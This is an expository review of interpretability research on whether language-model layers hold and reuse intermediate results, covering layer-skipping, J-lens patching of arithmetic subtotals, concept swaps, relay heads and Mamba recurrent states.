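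Ablation had no effect, which counts against a switch that the model needs, unless the removal was incomplete or other signals can also start the procedure. Steering at any single position had no effect either, so if there is a switch, it is probably spread over several tokens. But the representation could also be a by-product of ambiguity, and the strong steering may have disturbed something else. The evidence for a switch is considerably weaker here than in the repeat-or-switch experiment, where swapping two strategies produced the specific answer each called for.

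Adding the signal would be more informative than removing it. If the tokens start a search for a second meaning, adding them to a plain sentence at natural strength should trigger that search in Qwen, and the result should depend on the sentence. "The bank is closed" might produce the river meaning, and "the bat was heavy" the animal. A vector that only promotes words like "pun" or "poem" would make Qwen more likely to mention wordplay in both cases, but it wouldn't supply the second meaning.

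## Do later layers build on earlier results?

Working state implies *serial dependence*, meaning that a later step uses an earlier layer's result as input, whether as a value or as a switch. A model that solves (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 by computing the subtotals has to produce 21 before it can double it, and 42 before it can add 7.

A network could also do much of this work in parallel. The answer equals 4 * 2 + 17 * 2 + 7, so some neurons could produce 8 while others in the same layer produce 34, and a later layer could add both to 7 without any layer computing 4 + 17 = 21. Parallel work takes many neurons but few layers, while a longer chain of steps needs more layers because a transformer doesn't loop back to earlier layers while it produces a token.

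Deeper models tend to perform better. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found this among 132 models on a public leaderboard, even after controlling for width. But they concluded from their experiments that deeper models do the same kind of work in smaller steps, rather than using the extra layers to carry out longer chains of computation. In their view, a deeper model uses the second half of its layers to adjust the prediction.

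### Skipping a layer

Csordás and colleagues cite earlier work with similar findings. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that models still performed well after a layer was skipped or two neighbouring layers were swapped, except near the beginning and end of the stack. Gromov and colleagues removed half of a network's layers with little effect on its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but a larger effect on mathematics. However, swapping neighbours is a weak test of whether later layers build on earlier results. If layer 20 writes a subtotal that layer 35 reads, layer 20 still comes before layer 35 after layers 27 and 28 are swapped.

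The 2025 study measures the dependence between layers more directly. Its main subject is Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and its main material is ten random problems from GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. The researchers skip layer s by passing its input on unchanged. Then they compare what each later layer l adds to the residual stream with and without the skip:

change in layer l = ‖Δ(l) − Δ′(l)‖ / ‖Δ(l)‖, with Δ(l) = h(l+1) − h(l)

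Δ(l) is what layer l normally adds, Δ′(l) is what it adds when layer s is skipped, and ‖…‖ is the length of a vector. A value of 0 means layer l adds exactly what it normally does, so it doesn't depend on layer s. A value of 1 means the change is as large as the layer's normal contribution. The researchers took the largest value over all positions and problems so that a dependence that matters only occasionally would still show up.

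Layers in the first half strongly affected what later layers added. Layers in the second half affected it much less, although skipping them damaged the model's predictions about as much. Csordás and colleagues infer that the late layers make important but mostly independent contributions to the output instead of building on one another.

In a second version, they skipped the layer only up to a certain token and measured the effect only on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model then had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the top. The late layers therefore compute little at one token that the model uses at later tokens.

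Two other measurements change at about the same depth. Through most of the first half, each layer's contribution points partly against the existing vector, as if erasing something, while in the second half it mostly points along the vector and strengthens it. The logit lens's predictions also start to converge on the final prediction around the middle. This is consistent with the second part of the guess-then-refine account. The results were similar in the 8- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

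### Harder problems at the same depth

If a model solves problems in stages, it should use later layers for longer problems. Csordás and colleagues tested this by replacing one token's vector after a given layer with an average vector that contains nothing specific to the problem, then measuring how much the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model has already used the information it needs from that position.

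If a model calculated (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 in stages, the 7 should matter until a later layer than the 4, because the model needs it last. In the arithmetic example tested on Llama, all the tokens mattered about equally until the middle layers and very little afterwards. The pattern for a two-hop question was less clear, but the second half of the layers again seemed to take nothing useful from the question's tokens.

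To compare many problems, they computed a *depth score*:

d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

where e(l) is the effect of skipping layer l on later tokens. A higher score means that the important layers lie further up. They calculated it for 20 random problems at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, and for 20 questions with each number of hops from MQuAKE. The score didn't rise with difficulty or with the number of hops. The Qwen 3 models used more of their layers than the Llama models did, but they too used about the same number whatever the problem.

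The last experiment compared a small model with a large one, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 14B. For every pair of layers, the researchers trained a linear map f to predict the large model's vector from the small model's, and measured the error:

error = ‖h_large − f(h_small)‖ / ‖h_large‖

Layers in the large model were best predicted by layers at about the same relative depth in the small one, such as halfway up both models. If the large model used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, some of its vectors should instead have been hard to predict from any layer of the small one. The researchers conclude that the large model is probably a stretched version of the small one. They tried only one pair of models because training the maps took 80 GPU-days.

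A diagonal, where the layers of a small and a large model match by relative depth, is compatible with later layers building on earlier results. If the small model adds, doubles and adds again in three successive layers, and the large one spreads each step over two layers, their layers will match this way. The comparison is evidence about whether extra depth brings new kinds of computation, but it leaves open whether either model works in stages.

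### Three subtotals in order

The strongest evidence that later layers build on earlier results comes from the same arithmetic example in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, which can be reached through the intermediate results 21 and 42. At the last token of the prompt, the J-lens showed none of these three numbers in the first third of the model. All three then rose in the ranking together and separated about 71% of the way through the model. The number 21 reached the top first, 42 reached it about 8% of the model's depth later, and 49 ranked first only in the final layers.

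The order of the readout alone could reflect three guesses at the answer, each closer than the last. Gurnee and colleagues therefore patched each result. For the first subtotal, they averaged the model's vectors over many prompts where it equals some other number v, did the same for prompts where it is 21, and added the difference at a single layer:

h_new = h + μ(v) − μ(21)

Replacing 21 with another value v changed the answer to 2v + 7 at around 71% of the depth, but not at earlier or later layers. Patching 42 worked at around 79%, and patching 49 worked only in the last few layers. Changing 21 at 79% presumably comes too late because the model has already doubled it. If patching 21 had simply inserted a new answer, it should also have worked in the last few layers, where patching 49 does.

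The researchers also used the J-lens to draw a graph of how the results feed into one another in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and tested it with coordinate swaps over the upper half of the layers. The graph contained 21, 42, 49 and the word "doubled", as if the model had merged "times" and "2" into a single operation.

| Swap in Sonnet 4.5 | Answer if later steps use the new content | Result |
|---|---|---|
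| 21 becomes 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 became the top answer |
| 42 becomes 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 became the top answer |
| "Doubled" becomes "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 became the top answer |
| 7 becomes another number | 42 plus that number | More probable, but 49 stayed on top |
| 4 or 17 becomes another number | A different first sum | Almost no change |

The first two rows matter most. Both swaps put in 63, but the answer depended on which subtotal it replaced. A vector for 63 that only pushed the model towards a fixed answer couldn't produce both 133 and 70. The model must have applied different operations to it, probably because 63 appeared at different depths, once before the doubling and once after it.

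The last row suggests that the first addition takes place outside the J-space, so the swaps don't show how the model gets 21. In the graph, most of the influence on the output also passes through content that the J-lens can't name. The evidence comes from very few expressions in Anthropic's models, and Nanda's team couldn't replicate the arithmetic result in Qwen 3.6 27B.

### Which operation comes first?

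*Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala et al., 2025) has a larger sample but provides a weaker test. The researchers wrote 8,547 prompts with three one-digit numbers and two operations, such as "2 + 3 * 3 =", and kept the 4,401 that Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly. They then used the logit lens to look for the intermediate result, which is 9 in this example.

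The intermediate was the top-ranked token in 2,799 prompts, or 63.6%. It appeared in layers 16 to 27, all in the upper half of the model, and most often in layers 18 and 19. It always first reached the top rank after an MLP, not after attention. An MLP near the middle of the stack therefore seems to finish the first operation, and the model has several layers left for the second.

With numbers this small, some of the matches could be coincidences. In "(6 − 3) * 4", the intermediate is 3, which the model could have copied from the prompt. Comparing the 63.6% with the match rate for the wrong first step, such as 2 + 3 = 5 in "2 + 3 * 3", would show how much of it reflects the correct order of operations. A linear probe predicted the intermediate well from just after the first layer, but the probe may have relied only on the numbers used to compute the intermediate.

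Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues removed attention from the first layer, which made 95.7% of the answers wrong. This is unsurprising if the model needs attention to bring the numbers together. They also exchanged selected entries of the vectors for "+" and "*". In "2 + 3 * 3", this could shift the model from 11 towards 15, the answer if the addition comes first, so something in those vectors affects which operation the model treats as first. But they didn't replace the intermediate result, 9, with another number, so the model could have calculated it and still reached 11 without using it.

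Even so, the result makes it harder to describe the second half of a Llama model as only adjusting a prediction, because layers there write a number that the problem requires but that isn't the answer. That number may be working state, a wrong early answer or a by-product.

### Refinement that takes several steps

Refining a prediction can itself require a chain of steps. A good example is the *inside-outside algorithm*, a classic method for sentences whose structure is ambiguous. In "I saw him with the binoculars", either person may have the binoculars, and each reading groups the words differently. The inside pass works upwards from the words and calculates how well each possible grammatical unit explains a stretch of text:

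inside(stretch, symbol) = P(words in the stretch | symbol)

The outside pass then works down from the top and uses the rest of the sentence to decide between the readings:

outside(stretch, symbol) = P(all the other words, symbol)

To predict a missing word, the algorithm finishes by computing the outside values for the word's position. Each level depends on the results from the level before, both going up and going down.

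In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial language with this kind of ambiguity. Each sentence starts as one hidden symbol. In each of three rounds, rules replace every symbol with two or three others, producing a sentence of 8 to 27 tokens. These replacements form a tree with 1,872 possible shapes, and the model has to predict the last token without seeing the tree.

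In models with 6 and 12 layers, linear probes could read the deepest hidden symbol tested from about the middle layer onwards. Other probes, which predicted the missing token from the last position, kept improving through the second half of the layers until they came close to the best possible prediction. The models therefore seem to infer the hidden structure first and then use it to narrow down that token. But when every sentence had the same tree shape, a 3-layer model was enough, and after each layer a probe could make the best prediction possible with one more level of the grammar.

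Depth seems to matter for the ambiguous language. Parley reports that a 3-layer model did not reach the optimum on it, even with wider vectors and long training, and suggests that four layers may be the minimum. Six layers worked better still, but twelve brought almost no further gain.

The evidence comes from probes, so it doesn't show that the second half uses the hidden symbol or that the networks follow the algorithm step by step. But it allows another reading of two findings by Csordás and colleagues. A second half that improves the prediction layer by layer may still be computing in a chain, because each step of an outside pass depends on the previous one. In both the 6- and 12-layer models, the deepest symbol was available by the middle layers, so a linear map between the models might well produce a diagonal even if both work in stages.

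### How far the results conflict

In Opus 4.5, the chain from 21 to 42 to 49 lies entirely in the upper 30% of the model. In Llama 3.1, the layers in that range seem to depend on one another least. These findings conflict partly because of what the depth study measured.

The depth score counts only effects on later tokens. *All for One* found that language models can collect all the numbers at the last token and do the whole calculation there. The score can't detect such a calculation, because the chain of steps stays at one token. Erasing tokens can't reveal it either. The 4, the 2 and the 7 would all stop mattering at the same depth, once attention had copied them to the last token, even if the model then used them one after another. When Csordás and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama on arithmetic, the later layers became more important, but only at the last one or two tokens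 before the answer. They call this effect superficial, but a calculation of this kind would take place at those tokens.

The first skipping experiment doesn't have this problem, since it includes effects within a single token. But it measures the size of a change, not its importance. Suppose a late layer adds a vector of length 10, including a component of length 1, at right angles to the rest, that represents 42. If skipping an earlier layer removes the 21 and the late layer therefore no longer adds this component, the measured change is only 10%, even though the model now gets the answer wrong. This is a realistic worry, given how much the small J-space component affects Sonnet 4.5's answers. Several neighbouring layers may also write the same subtotal, so skipping one would leave most of it in place.

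The depth score could miss a short chain for a similar reason. If 40 layers are equally important, the score is 20.5. If a harder problem makes layers 30 to 32 50% more important, the score rises to only 20.9. With 20 random problems per level, noise could easily hide a shift that small.

The tasks differ as well. MATH comes with worked solutions, and if the model reads or writes the steps as text, a hard problem may need a longer answer rather than more layers per token. This can't explain the MQuAKE result, because MQuAKE's answers are names. But some of the randomly chosen questions may have been too hard for the models to answer without written steps, in which case there would have been no successful chain to find.

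Some of the conflict remains. In Sonnet 4.5's graph, the result 49 receives strong input in the late layers directly from the position of the 7. Csordás and colleagues looked in Llama for this pattern, in which the last number stays relevant longest, but didn't find it. The two models may work differently, or the Llama example may not have required using the numbers in that order.

The depth study itself contains exceptions. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers seemed to work independently, and the model combined their results only from around layer 40. The researchers also trained models with 244 million parameters from scratch on arithmetic, and these did use more depth for later steps. The effect was stronger when the models were trained to predict only the answers and not the questions, which are mostly unpredictable. This change also raised accuracy on chains of multiplication and division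 longer than those in training, from 41% to 48% in an ordinary transformer and from 36% to 63% in a model that reuses the same layers several times. The researchers judged the use of depth from only four examples, but the results suggest that the training task affects whether a transformer works in stages.

### An experiment on one model

The remaining disagreement calls for both kinds of measurement on the same model and prompts. Llama 3.1 70B would be suitable, with expressions of one to four operations that it answers correctly without written steps. The experimenter would change the first subtotal at the last token and check whether the second subtotal and the answer also change. The decisive step is to repeat this while holding the second subtotal at its original value in all later layers.

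| After changing 21 to 22 | Answer with 42 left free to change | Answer with 42 held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The model doubles the 21 and then adds 7 | 51 | 49 |
| The model uses 21, but 42 is a by-product | 51 | 51 |
| The model doesn't use 21 | 49 | 49 |

Only the first row describes a chain of three results. The swaps in Sonnet 4.5 come close to showing such a chain, but a model that fits the second row would also answer 133 when 63 replaces 21. Before holding 42 fixed, the experimenter would have to confirm that changing it alone changes the answer. Otherwise, holding it fixed might have no effect simply because the direction for 42 is wrong. Longer expressions would then show whether each additional operation adds another window in later layers.

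The researchers would also skip layers in the same runs and measure the changes at the last token. If the swaps show a chain but skipping suggests that the late layers are independent, then the skipping measure is too coarse to detect working state. If the swaps show no chain in Llama either, but the same procedure still shows one in Claude, then the results differ because of a difference between the models.

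## Which later computations read the stored content?

When Claude Opus 4.5 solves (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, a later layer reads the 21 and doubles it. The 21 may be a private variable, which one circuit writes and only one other circuit reads. It may instead be in a shared store, in a format many circuits can read, so that the model can use the same representation to answer any question about the number. Or the model may keep some content mainly to use when producing later words.

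Changing working state should have different effects depending on what reads it. If it is a private variable, the change should alter one kind of answer. If it is an entry in a shared store, the change should alter every answer that depends on it. If it is kept for later words, the change should take effect later in the text.

### One swap, several questions

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests whether different later computations read the same stored content. It uses prompts that call for different facts about France, such as "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of". In each prompt, the researchers made the same swap between the J-lens vectors for France and China at every position in a band of middle layers. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent.

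The full test had four categories: countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four questions and twelve swaps per question, which makes 192 trials. The answer that fit the new subject ranked first in 76 of them. Doubling the size of the change raised this to 101.

The success rate varied widely by category. The swap worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words. The other 34 successes were with months and animals, and the swap worked more often with months.

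The country result is strong evidence against private variables. Even if all six failures fell on the same question, the swap would still have worked for that question half the time, so all four kinds of country question must use the swapped content. The effect does not seem to be limited to Claude. Wang and Reid (2026) report in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* that in their earlier work on Qwen 3.6 27B, a slightly different edit produced the requested answer in 80 of 192 trials.

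Two other explanations of the result remain, and neither requires a store that many circuits read. The J-lens vector for China may already contain some "Beijing", some "Chinese" and some "Asia". Gurnee and colleagues tested for such overlap on two-hop questions, but they don't report the same test for these prompts. Alternatively, a single general-purpose circuit may take a country and a relation and look up the answer. Only that circuit would then read the content, even though the content is used to answer many questions.

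### Why weak loading makes a swap fail

Gurnee and colleagues found that the swaps mostly failed where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens to begin with. They measured this as the concept's *workspace loading*:

loading = average of cos(h, v)

where h is the residual-stream vector in the unmodified run, v is the concept's J-lens vector, and the average covers the positions of the subject and of the answer. Countries had the highest loading and number words the lowest.

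This matters because, under the swap formula, the size of the change depends on how much of each concept h contains. If h contains 5 units of "France" and none of "China", the swap removes 5 units of "France" and adds 5 of "China", which is a large change. If h contains only 0.5 units of "seven" and none of "four", the swap changes the vector by a tenth as much, and later layers still receive whatever else in the vector represents seven.

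The failures fit this explanation. The model's top answer was usually still correct for the original subject, but the answer for the new subject often appeared lower in its ranking. A change in the right direction that was too small would produce this pattern, and would explain why doubling the change helped.

The loading is weak for number words, possibly because the model works with small numbers outside the J-space or represents them along directions that the J-lens vectors for "four" and "seven" capture badly. Gurnee and colleagues leave both possibilities open. A third possible reason is that the number word appears in the prompt, so layers below the band may already have looked up the answer.

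Swapping 21 or 42 for 63 redirected Sonnet 4.5's arithmetic, so the model can use numbers in the J-space in at least some cases. One could repeat the number-word test with directions made by averaging the model's vectors over many prompts, as the researchers did for the subtotals in Opus 4.5. If one direction for "seven" worked for all four questions, the store would be shared and the J-lens vector would be the problem. If each question needed a different direction, the model would be storing a separate copy for each.

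### How strongly the next layer responds

The model's weights provide another kind of evidence, because a format that many circuits read should get a strong response from them. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into the MLP of the next layer and measured the size of its output compared with that for random directions r of the same length:

gain(v) = ‖MLP(v)‖ / median of ‖MLP(r)‖

A gain of 1 means the MLP responds to v as it does to a typical random direction. For J-lens vectors, the gain was close to 1 in the early layers, rose to about 10 in the band where the lens gives coherent words, and fell again in the last layers. For the directions that individual MLP neurons write to the stream, the gain stayed near 1 in every layer.

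Some of this advantage is built in, because J-lens vectors, unlike most random directions, are by construction directions that later layers tend to respond to. The MLP also normally receives a full residual-stream vector rather than a single direction, and its response to "spider" may depend on what else that vector contains. The researchers describe the measure as a first approximation.

A few neurons could produce a large response, so the researchers also measured how many neurons read the content. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns a large dictionary of directions, a few of which add up to approximately any given vector. They ranked these directions by how sharply the J-lens picks out a few words for each one, and drew six samples of equal size from different parts of the ranking. Then they found the sampled direction that best matched each neuron's input weights.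 If the weights were equally likely to match any sample, each sample would contain the best match for about 17% of neurons. In the early part of the band, the sample with the sharpest readouts contained the best match for up to 42% of neurons, compared with 6% for the sample from the bottom half of the ranking.

Many neurons therefore read J-lens directions, but they may not read the same ones. A thousand neurons could each respond to a different word, leaving each word with only one reader. This measure would give much the same result if the middle layers held private variables like these in a common format. The researchers also added up the strength of each direction's connections to neurons, counting only connections too strong to be due to chance. J-lens vectors again scored well above random directions, though a few very strong connections could again explain the result.

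The country swaps are therefore better evidence of sharing than the weights. Finding out how many circuits read "France" would require blocking its path to individual MLPs and attention heads, and checking whether the same ones matter for the capital, the language and the continent.

### How much the store holds

If many computations share one store, its size limits what they can work with at once. A middle-layer vector typically contains about 25 active J-lens vectors, which together account for at most a tenth of its variation.

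Twenty-five vectors may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model long lists of words and applied the lens at each comma. When a list contained only "shark" so far, the lens already showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". They then compared 80-word lists from a single category with lists of unrelated words, and counted a word as present if it ranked in the top 25 at any layer of the band.

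When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words the model had read were present at any comma, and the number didn't grow as the list went on. At a single layer, only one or two were present. When the words came from one category, nearly all 80 were present after the first few items, including words the model hadn't read yet. In this case the lens is evidently showing the category, spread over the vectors of its members, rather than a record of the list.

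When colours followed eight animals, colour words dominated the readout after the first colour. This result may exaggerate how much the words compete for space in the vector, because the readout is a ranked list with only 25 places. If many colour words score higher than "shark", "shark" drops off the list even if the vector contains as much of it as before.

In another experiment, the model had to hold two items at once while copying a sentence, and how often they appeared at the same tokens depended on their type. Two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, appeared together about as often as expected by chance. Where one was in the lens's top ten, the other was too in 46% of cases, compared with 53% in a control that took the two from separate prompts. For a concept and the answer to a calculation, the figure was only 9%, compared with 29% in the control. The answer reached the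 top five somewhere in the sentence in 95% of trials when the calculation was the only task, but in 72% when the model also had to hold a concept.

The model can easily hold related words together, but a calculation seems to need a token mostly to itself. Transformers can work around this limit by using different tokens for different things and combining the results later through attention.

### Content for later words

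In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues distinguished two reasons why a vector might contain information about words further ahead. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something because it will be useful at a later position, even though it doesn't help predict the next word. With *breadcrumbs*, the model computes something because it helps predict the next word, and it happens to be useful at later positions too. For example, if "basketball" becomes active at "Michael Jordan", it is a breadcrumb if the model computes it to help predict the next word, and pre-cached if it helps only with a question about sport that may come later.

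Ordinary training rewards computation at each position for helping to predict both the next word and later words. Wu and colleagues also trained models in which errors at later words had no influence on what the model learned to compute at earlier ones, so each position learned only to predict its own next word. In an artificial task, they found clear pre-caching, where the model computes something that is useful only for later predictions. On natural language, they found more evidence for breadcrumbs, where what the model computes to predict the next word also helps with later ones, though pre-caching increased somewhat in larger models. Those models were small by current standards, and more recent experiments on Claude give examples of content that affects later words.

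One computation that reads stored content is the writing of a rhyming line. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the stored "fight" with "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light".

The swap also changed the word before the rhyme from "coming" to "morning", which suits the new rhyme, "light". If the "fight" vector were only a delayed instruction to say "fight", the swap would have changed only the last word. However, a simple association could also explain the change, since "light" makes "morning" more likely in most contexts. A stricter test would use rhyme words that need different articles, such as "owl" and "towel", and check whether the swap changes "an" to "a", because neither rhyme word has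 any general association with its article.

The rhyme result is consistent with both pre-caching and breadcrumbs, because information about the rhyme helps the model choose "coming" as well as "fight". The swap covered every position, so it doesn't show whether the model stored the rhyme at the line break and read it from there or recomputed it at each word. The result also comes from one couplet from Claude, and Nanda's team couldn't replicate it in Qwen.

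Some prompts that ask the model to think of an item and not reveal it yet come closer to pre-caching. In seven such prompts, the item the model later named already ranked at or near the top of the lens output while the model was reading the user's instruction. This was typically not true of the model before it was trained as an assistant. The item does little to help predict the rest of the instruction. But nobody tested whether changing the item at that point would change the answer, and the model may have favoured the same popular item both times.

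One experiment tests whether later words depend on stored content by inserting a concept into the model's activations. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked it to report anything it noticed. They then added the J-lens vector for a word such as "lightning" throughout the user's message. In most trials, the model named the word at the point in its answer where the report was due, and not earlier. The vector's effect therefore depended on whether a later position required the word.

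### The heads that carry it forward

An inserted "lightning" can reach the answer only if attention carries it there. Gurnee and colleagues looked for heads that specialise in this, which they call broadcast heads, though *relay heads* is a more neutral name. They passed every J-lens vector through each head's output-value circuit, W_O W_V, which determines what the head copies. A relay head should produce a large output that still points towards the original word. If "spider" goes in, the result should be closer to "spider" than to "ant" or "web". They chose the 1% of heads in the band that did best on both measures, and most of these were in the band's first half.

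They then set the output of these heads to zero at every position and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

| Measurement | Without the relay heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the lens's original top 25 words still in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Positions where the predicted next word changed | 5% | 2% |
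| Rate of reporting an inserted concept (0.54 with all heads in place) | 0.09 | Slightly above the normal rate |

The researchers picked these heads for their ability to copy J-lens vectors, so some of the drop in the first row was to be expected. But about 17 of the 25 words survived even at the most affected layers, so much of what the lens shows at a position must come from other heads or from computation at the position itself.

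The last row is better evidence that the model keeps content for later words. Removing the relay heads had little effect on next-word prediction in ordinary text, but the model could then rarely report a concept from earlier in the prompt. Such heads would be unnecessary if only the next few layers at the same position read the content. However, the experimenters supplied the concept, so this test doesn't show whether the heads also carry results the model works out itself. Removing them while the model answers two-hop questions or completes a rhyme would test that.

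*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) reports a preliminary result on naturally occurring content. It is a commentary by two neuroscientists whom Anthropic invited to respond to the paper. They proposed a test based on experiments in which an animal has to link two events separated by a pause, and Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the paper, adapted it for Claude. The last word of each sequence depends on the first. For example, "river" always comes last when "violin" comes first, with a varying number of other words in between. Removing J-space content impaired the prediction of the last word when there was a gap, but not when the two words were adjacent. This suggests that the model uses the J-space to connect distant words. Another possibility is that the task is harder with a gap, so any damage would show there first. The commentary gives no figures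 that would help decide between these explanations.

### Models with a recurrent state

A transformer doesn't have to carry old content along in its current vector, because attention can go back and read the earlier position. Mamba models work differently. They have no attention, and everything from the earlier text has to fit into a *recurrent state* of fixed size, which each layer updates at every token:

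s(t) = A s(t−1) + B x(t)

y(t) = C s(t) + D x(t)

Here s is the state, x is the layer's input at the current token, and y is the output the layer computes from both and passes on towards the residual stream. A, B, C and D are matrices, some of which depend on the input. Content can therefore be in the residual stream at the current token, in the state that carries over to the next token, or in both.

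In September 2026, Wang and Reid extended the J-lens to the state and applied it to four Mamba models with 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters. They used Gurnee and colleagues' six sets of prompts with known intermediates. Reading the state and the residual stream together recovered more intermediates than reading the residual stream alone, on all six sets in two of the models and on five in the other two. The table gives some of the results for Mamba-2, where a score of 1 means the lens always ranks the intermediate first.

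| Prompts | Residual stream | State | Both | Both, with the state's entries scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop questions | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.431 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.515 |
| Typos | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.350 |
| Word associations | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.117 |

In one example, the state seems to have kept an intermediate answer while the residual stream processed other words. The prompt was "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with", and the intermediate was Seattle. At layer 28 of 64, the state lens ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the last token. In the residual stream, "Seattle" also appeared at "Needle", but it fell out of the top 100 at every layer over the tokens "its northern border" and returned at the end of the prompt.

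One exception is a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald. The model correctly answered 5, although "May" appeared in the residual stream near the end and never reached the top 100 in the state. The model may not have needed to store "May" if it worked out the month only when it was about to use it.

Word lists gave broader evidence. Towards the end of an 80-word list, 6 to 8 earlier words appeared in the state lens's top five at one or more layers in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and a version of Mamba-3. The figure for Pythia 2.8B, a transformer of similar size to the first two, was 2.1. But the count depends heavily on how many layers are read, and Pythia has only 32. In Mamba-1, the count rose from 0.3 to 7.5 when Wang and Reid read all 63 layers for which they had a state lens instead of a few. The comparison also does not measure what Pythia can retrieve through attention, which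 can still reach the earlier words at their own positions.

Swaps were much less successful than readouts. Wang and Reid swapped the intermediates of two-hop questions in the state and the residual stream at once, and the three models gave the requested answer in only 6 or 7 of 90 trials. The models had answered only 20 to 27 of the original questions correctly, so there were few successful two-step computations to redirect.

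They also tried a modified edit. A swap can push in the wrong direction if the vector happens to contain more of the new concept than of the old one. The modified version always pushes towards the new concept:

h_new = h + |h·a| (b − a)

where a and b are the directions for the old and the new concept, each of length one. It made the models very likely to *name* the new concept. In Mamba-2, the concept reached the top five in 333 of 335 trials, up from 114 with the swap. But on two-hop questions, the models often just said the new concept. If the edit replaces Einstein with Newton and the question asks for the scientist's first name, the answer should be "Isaac", but an output of "Newton" is a typical failure. The edit makes a word available for output without making it available to the lookup.

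In Mamba-3, the modified edit produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials when Wang and Reid applied it to the state alone, and in none when they applied it to both the state and the residual stream. Perhaps the additional edit to the residual stream made the model output the concept before any layer could use it, but they didn't test this. The difference still shows that the lookup can sometimes read the edited concept from the state.

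### Working memory or global workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues took the name "global workspace" from the psychologist Bernard Baars's theory of the human brain. In this theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work mostly separately, and a selected piece of information enters a workspace that all of them can read. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop a version that describes how neurons could do this. The theory is meant to explain conscious access, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

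The term "working memory" implies only that a system holds a limited amount of content for use in the current task. It doesn't imply that many separate processors can read that content.

| Property | The human workspace, according to Dehaene and Naccache | The J-space in Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Many specialised processors | The same country swap changes several kinds of answer, but the number of circuits involved is unknown |
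| Capacity | One representation at a time; working memory is usually put at 3 or 4 items | About 25 vectors, but only one or two unrelated words per layer |
| Entry | Sudden and all-or-nothing | A blend of two countries switches sharply to one or the other from about 38% of the model's depth |
| Location | Neurons with long-range connections, mostly in certain areas | Directions in the same vectors that hold everything else |
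| Duration | Loops between brain areas sustain the content | No loops within a pass through the layers |

Dehaene and Naccache consider the similarities extensive and call the paper a landmark. They first objected that 25 concepts was far more than people can hold in mind. After the list experiments, they noted that the J-space seems to contain only a few coherent ideas and suggested treating its content as a single context. They had also asked for evidence of sudden entry, and the experiment with blended countries provides some. They regard the lack of sustained activity as a key difference, though they think successive layers and the words the model writes may partly take its place.

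The evidence supports "workspace" better than "global". The country swaps show that the model can use the same content to answer several questions, which is more than "working memory" implies. But Gurnee and colleagues haven't shown that the rest of the model consists of separate specialised processors, and without those it is unclear what the content would be broadcast to. Swaps of number words failed entirely and swaps of animals mostly failed, so sharing may also be limited to some kinds of content.

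The term "working memory" is also imperfect because it suggests content that lasts. In Opus 4.5, replacing the 21 changed the answer only within a narrow range of layers. Within one position, the stored result is more like a subtotal that the model uses once. The record at earlier positions does last, and attention can reread it without the fading that limits human memory. Gurnee and colleagues compare this with a theory that people keep some items in temporary changes to the connections between neurons and reactivate them when needed. Mamba's recurrent state fits the ordinary meaning of "memory" better, because the model has to keep updating it to retain anything.

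Through attention, a layer can read from an earlier position only what the layers below it computed there. If the model finishes a calculation at layer 60 of one token, layer 20 of the next token can't read the result. The model has to write the result out as a word before its lower layers can use it.
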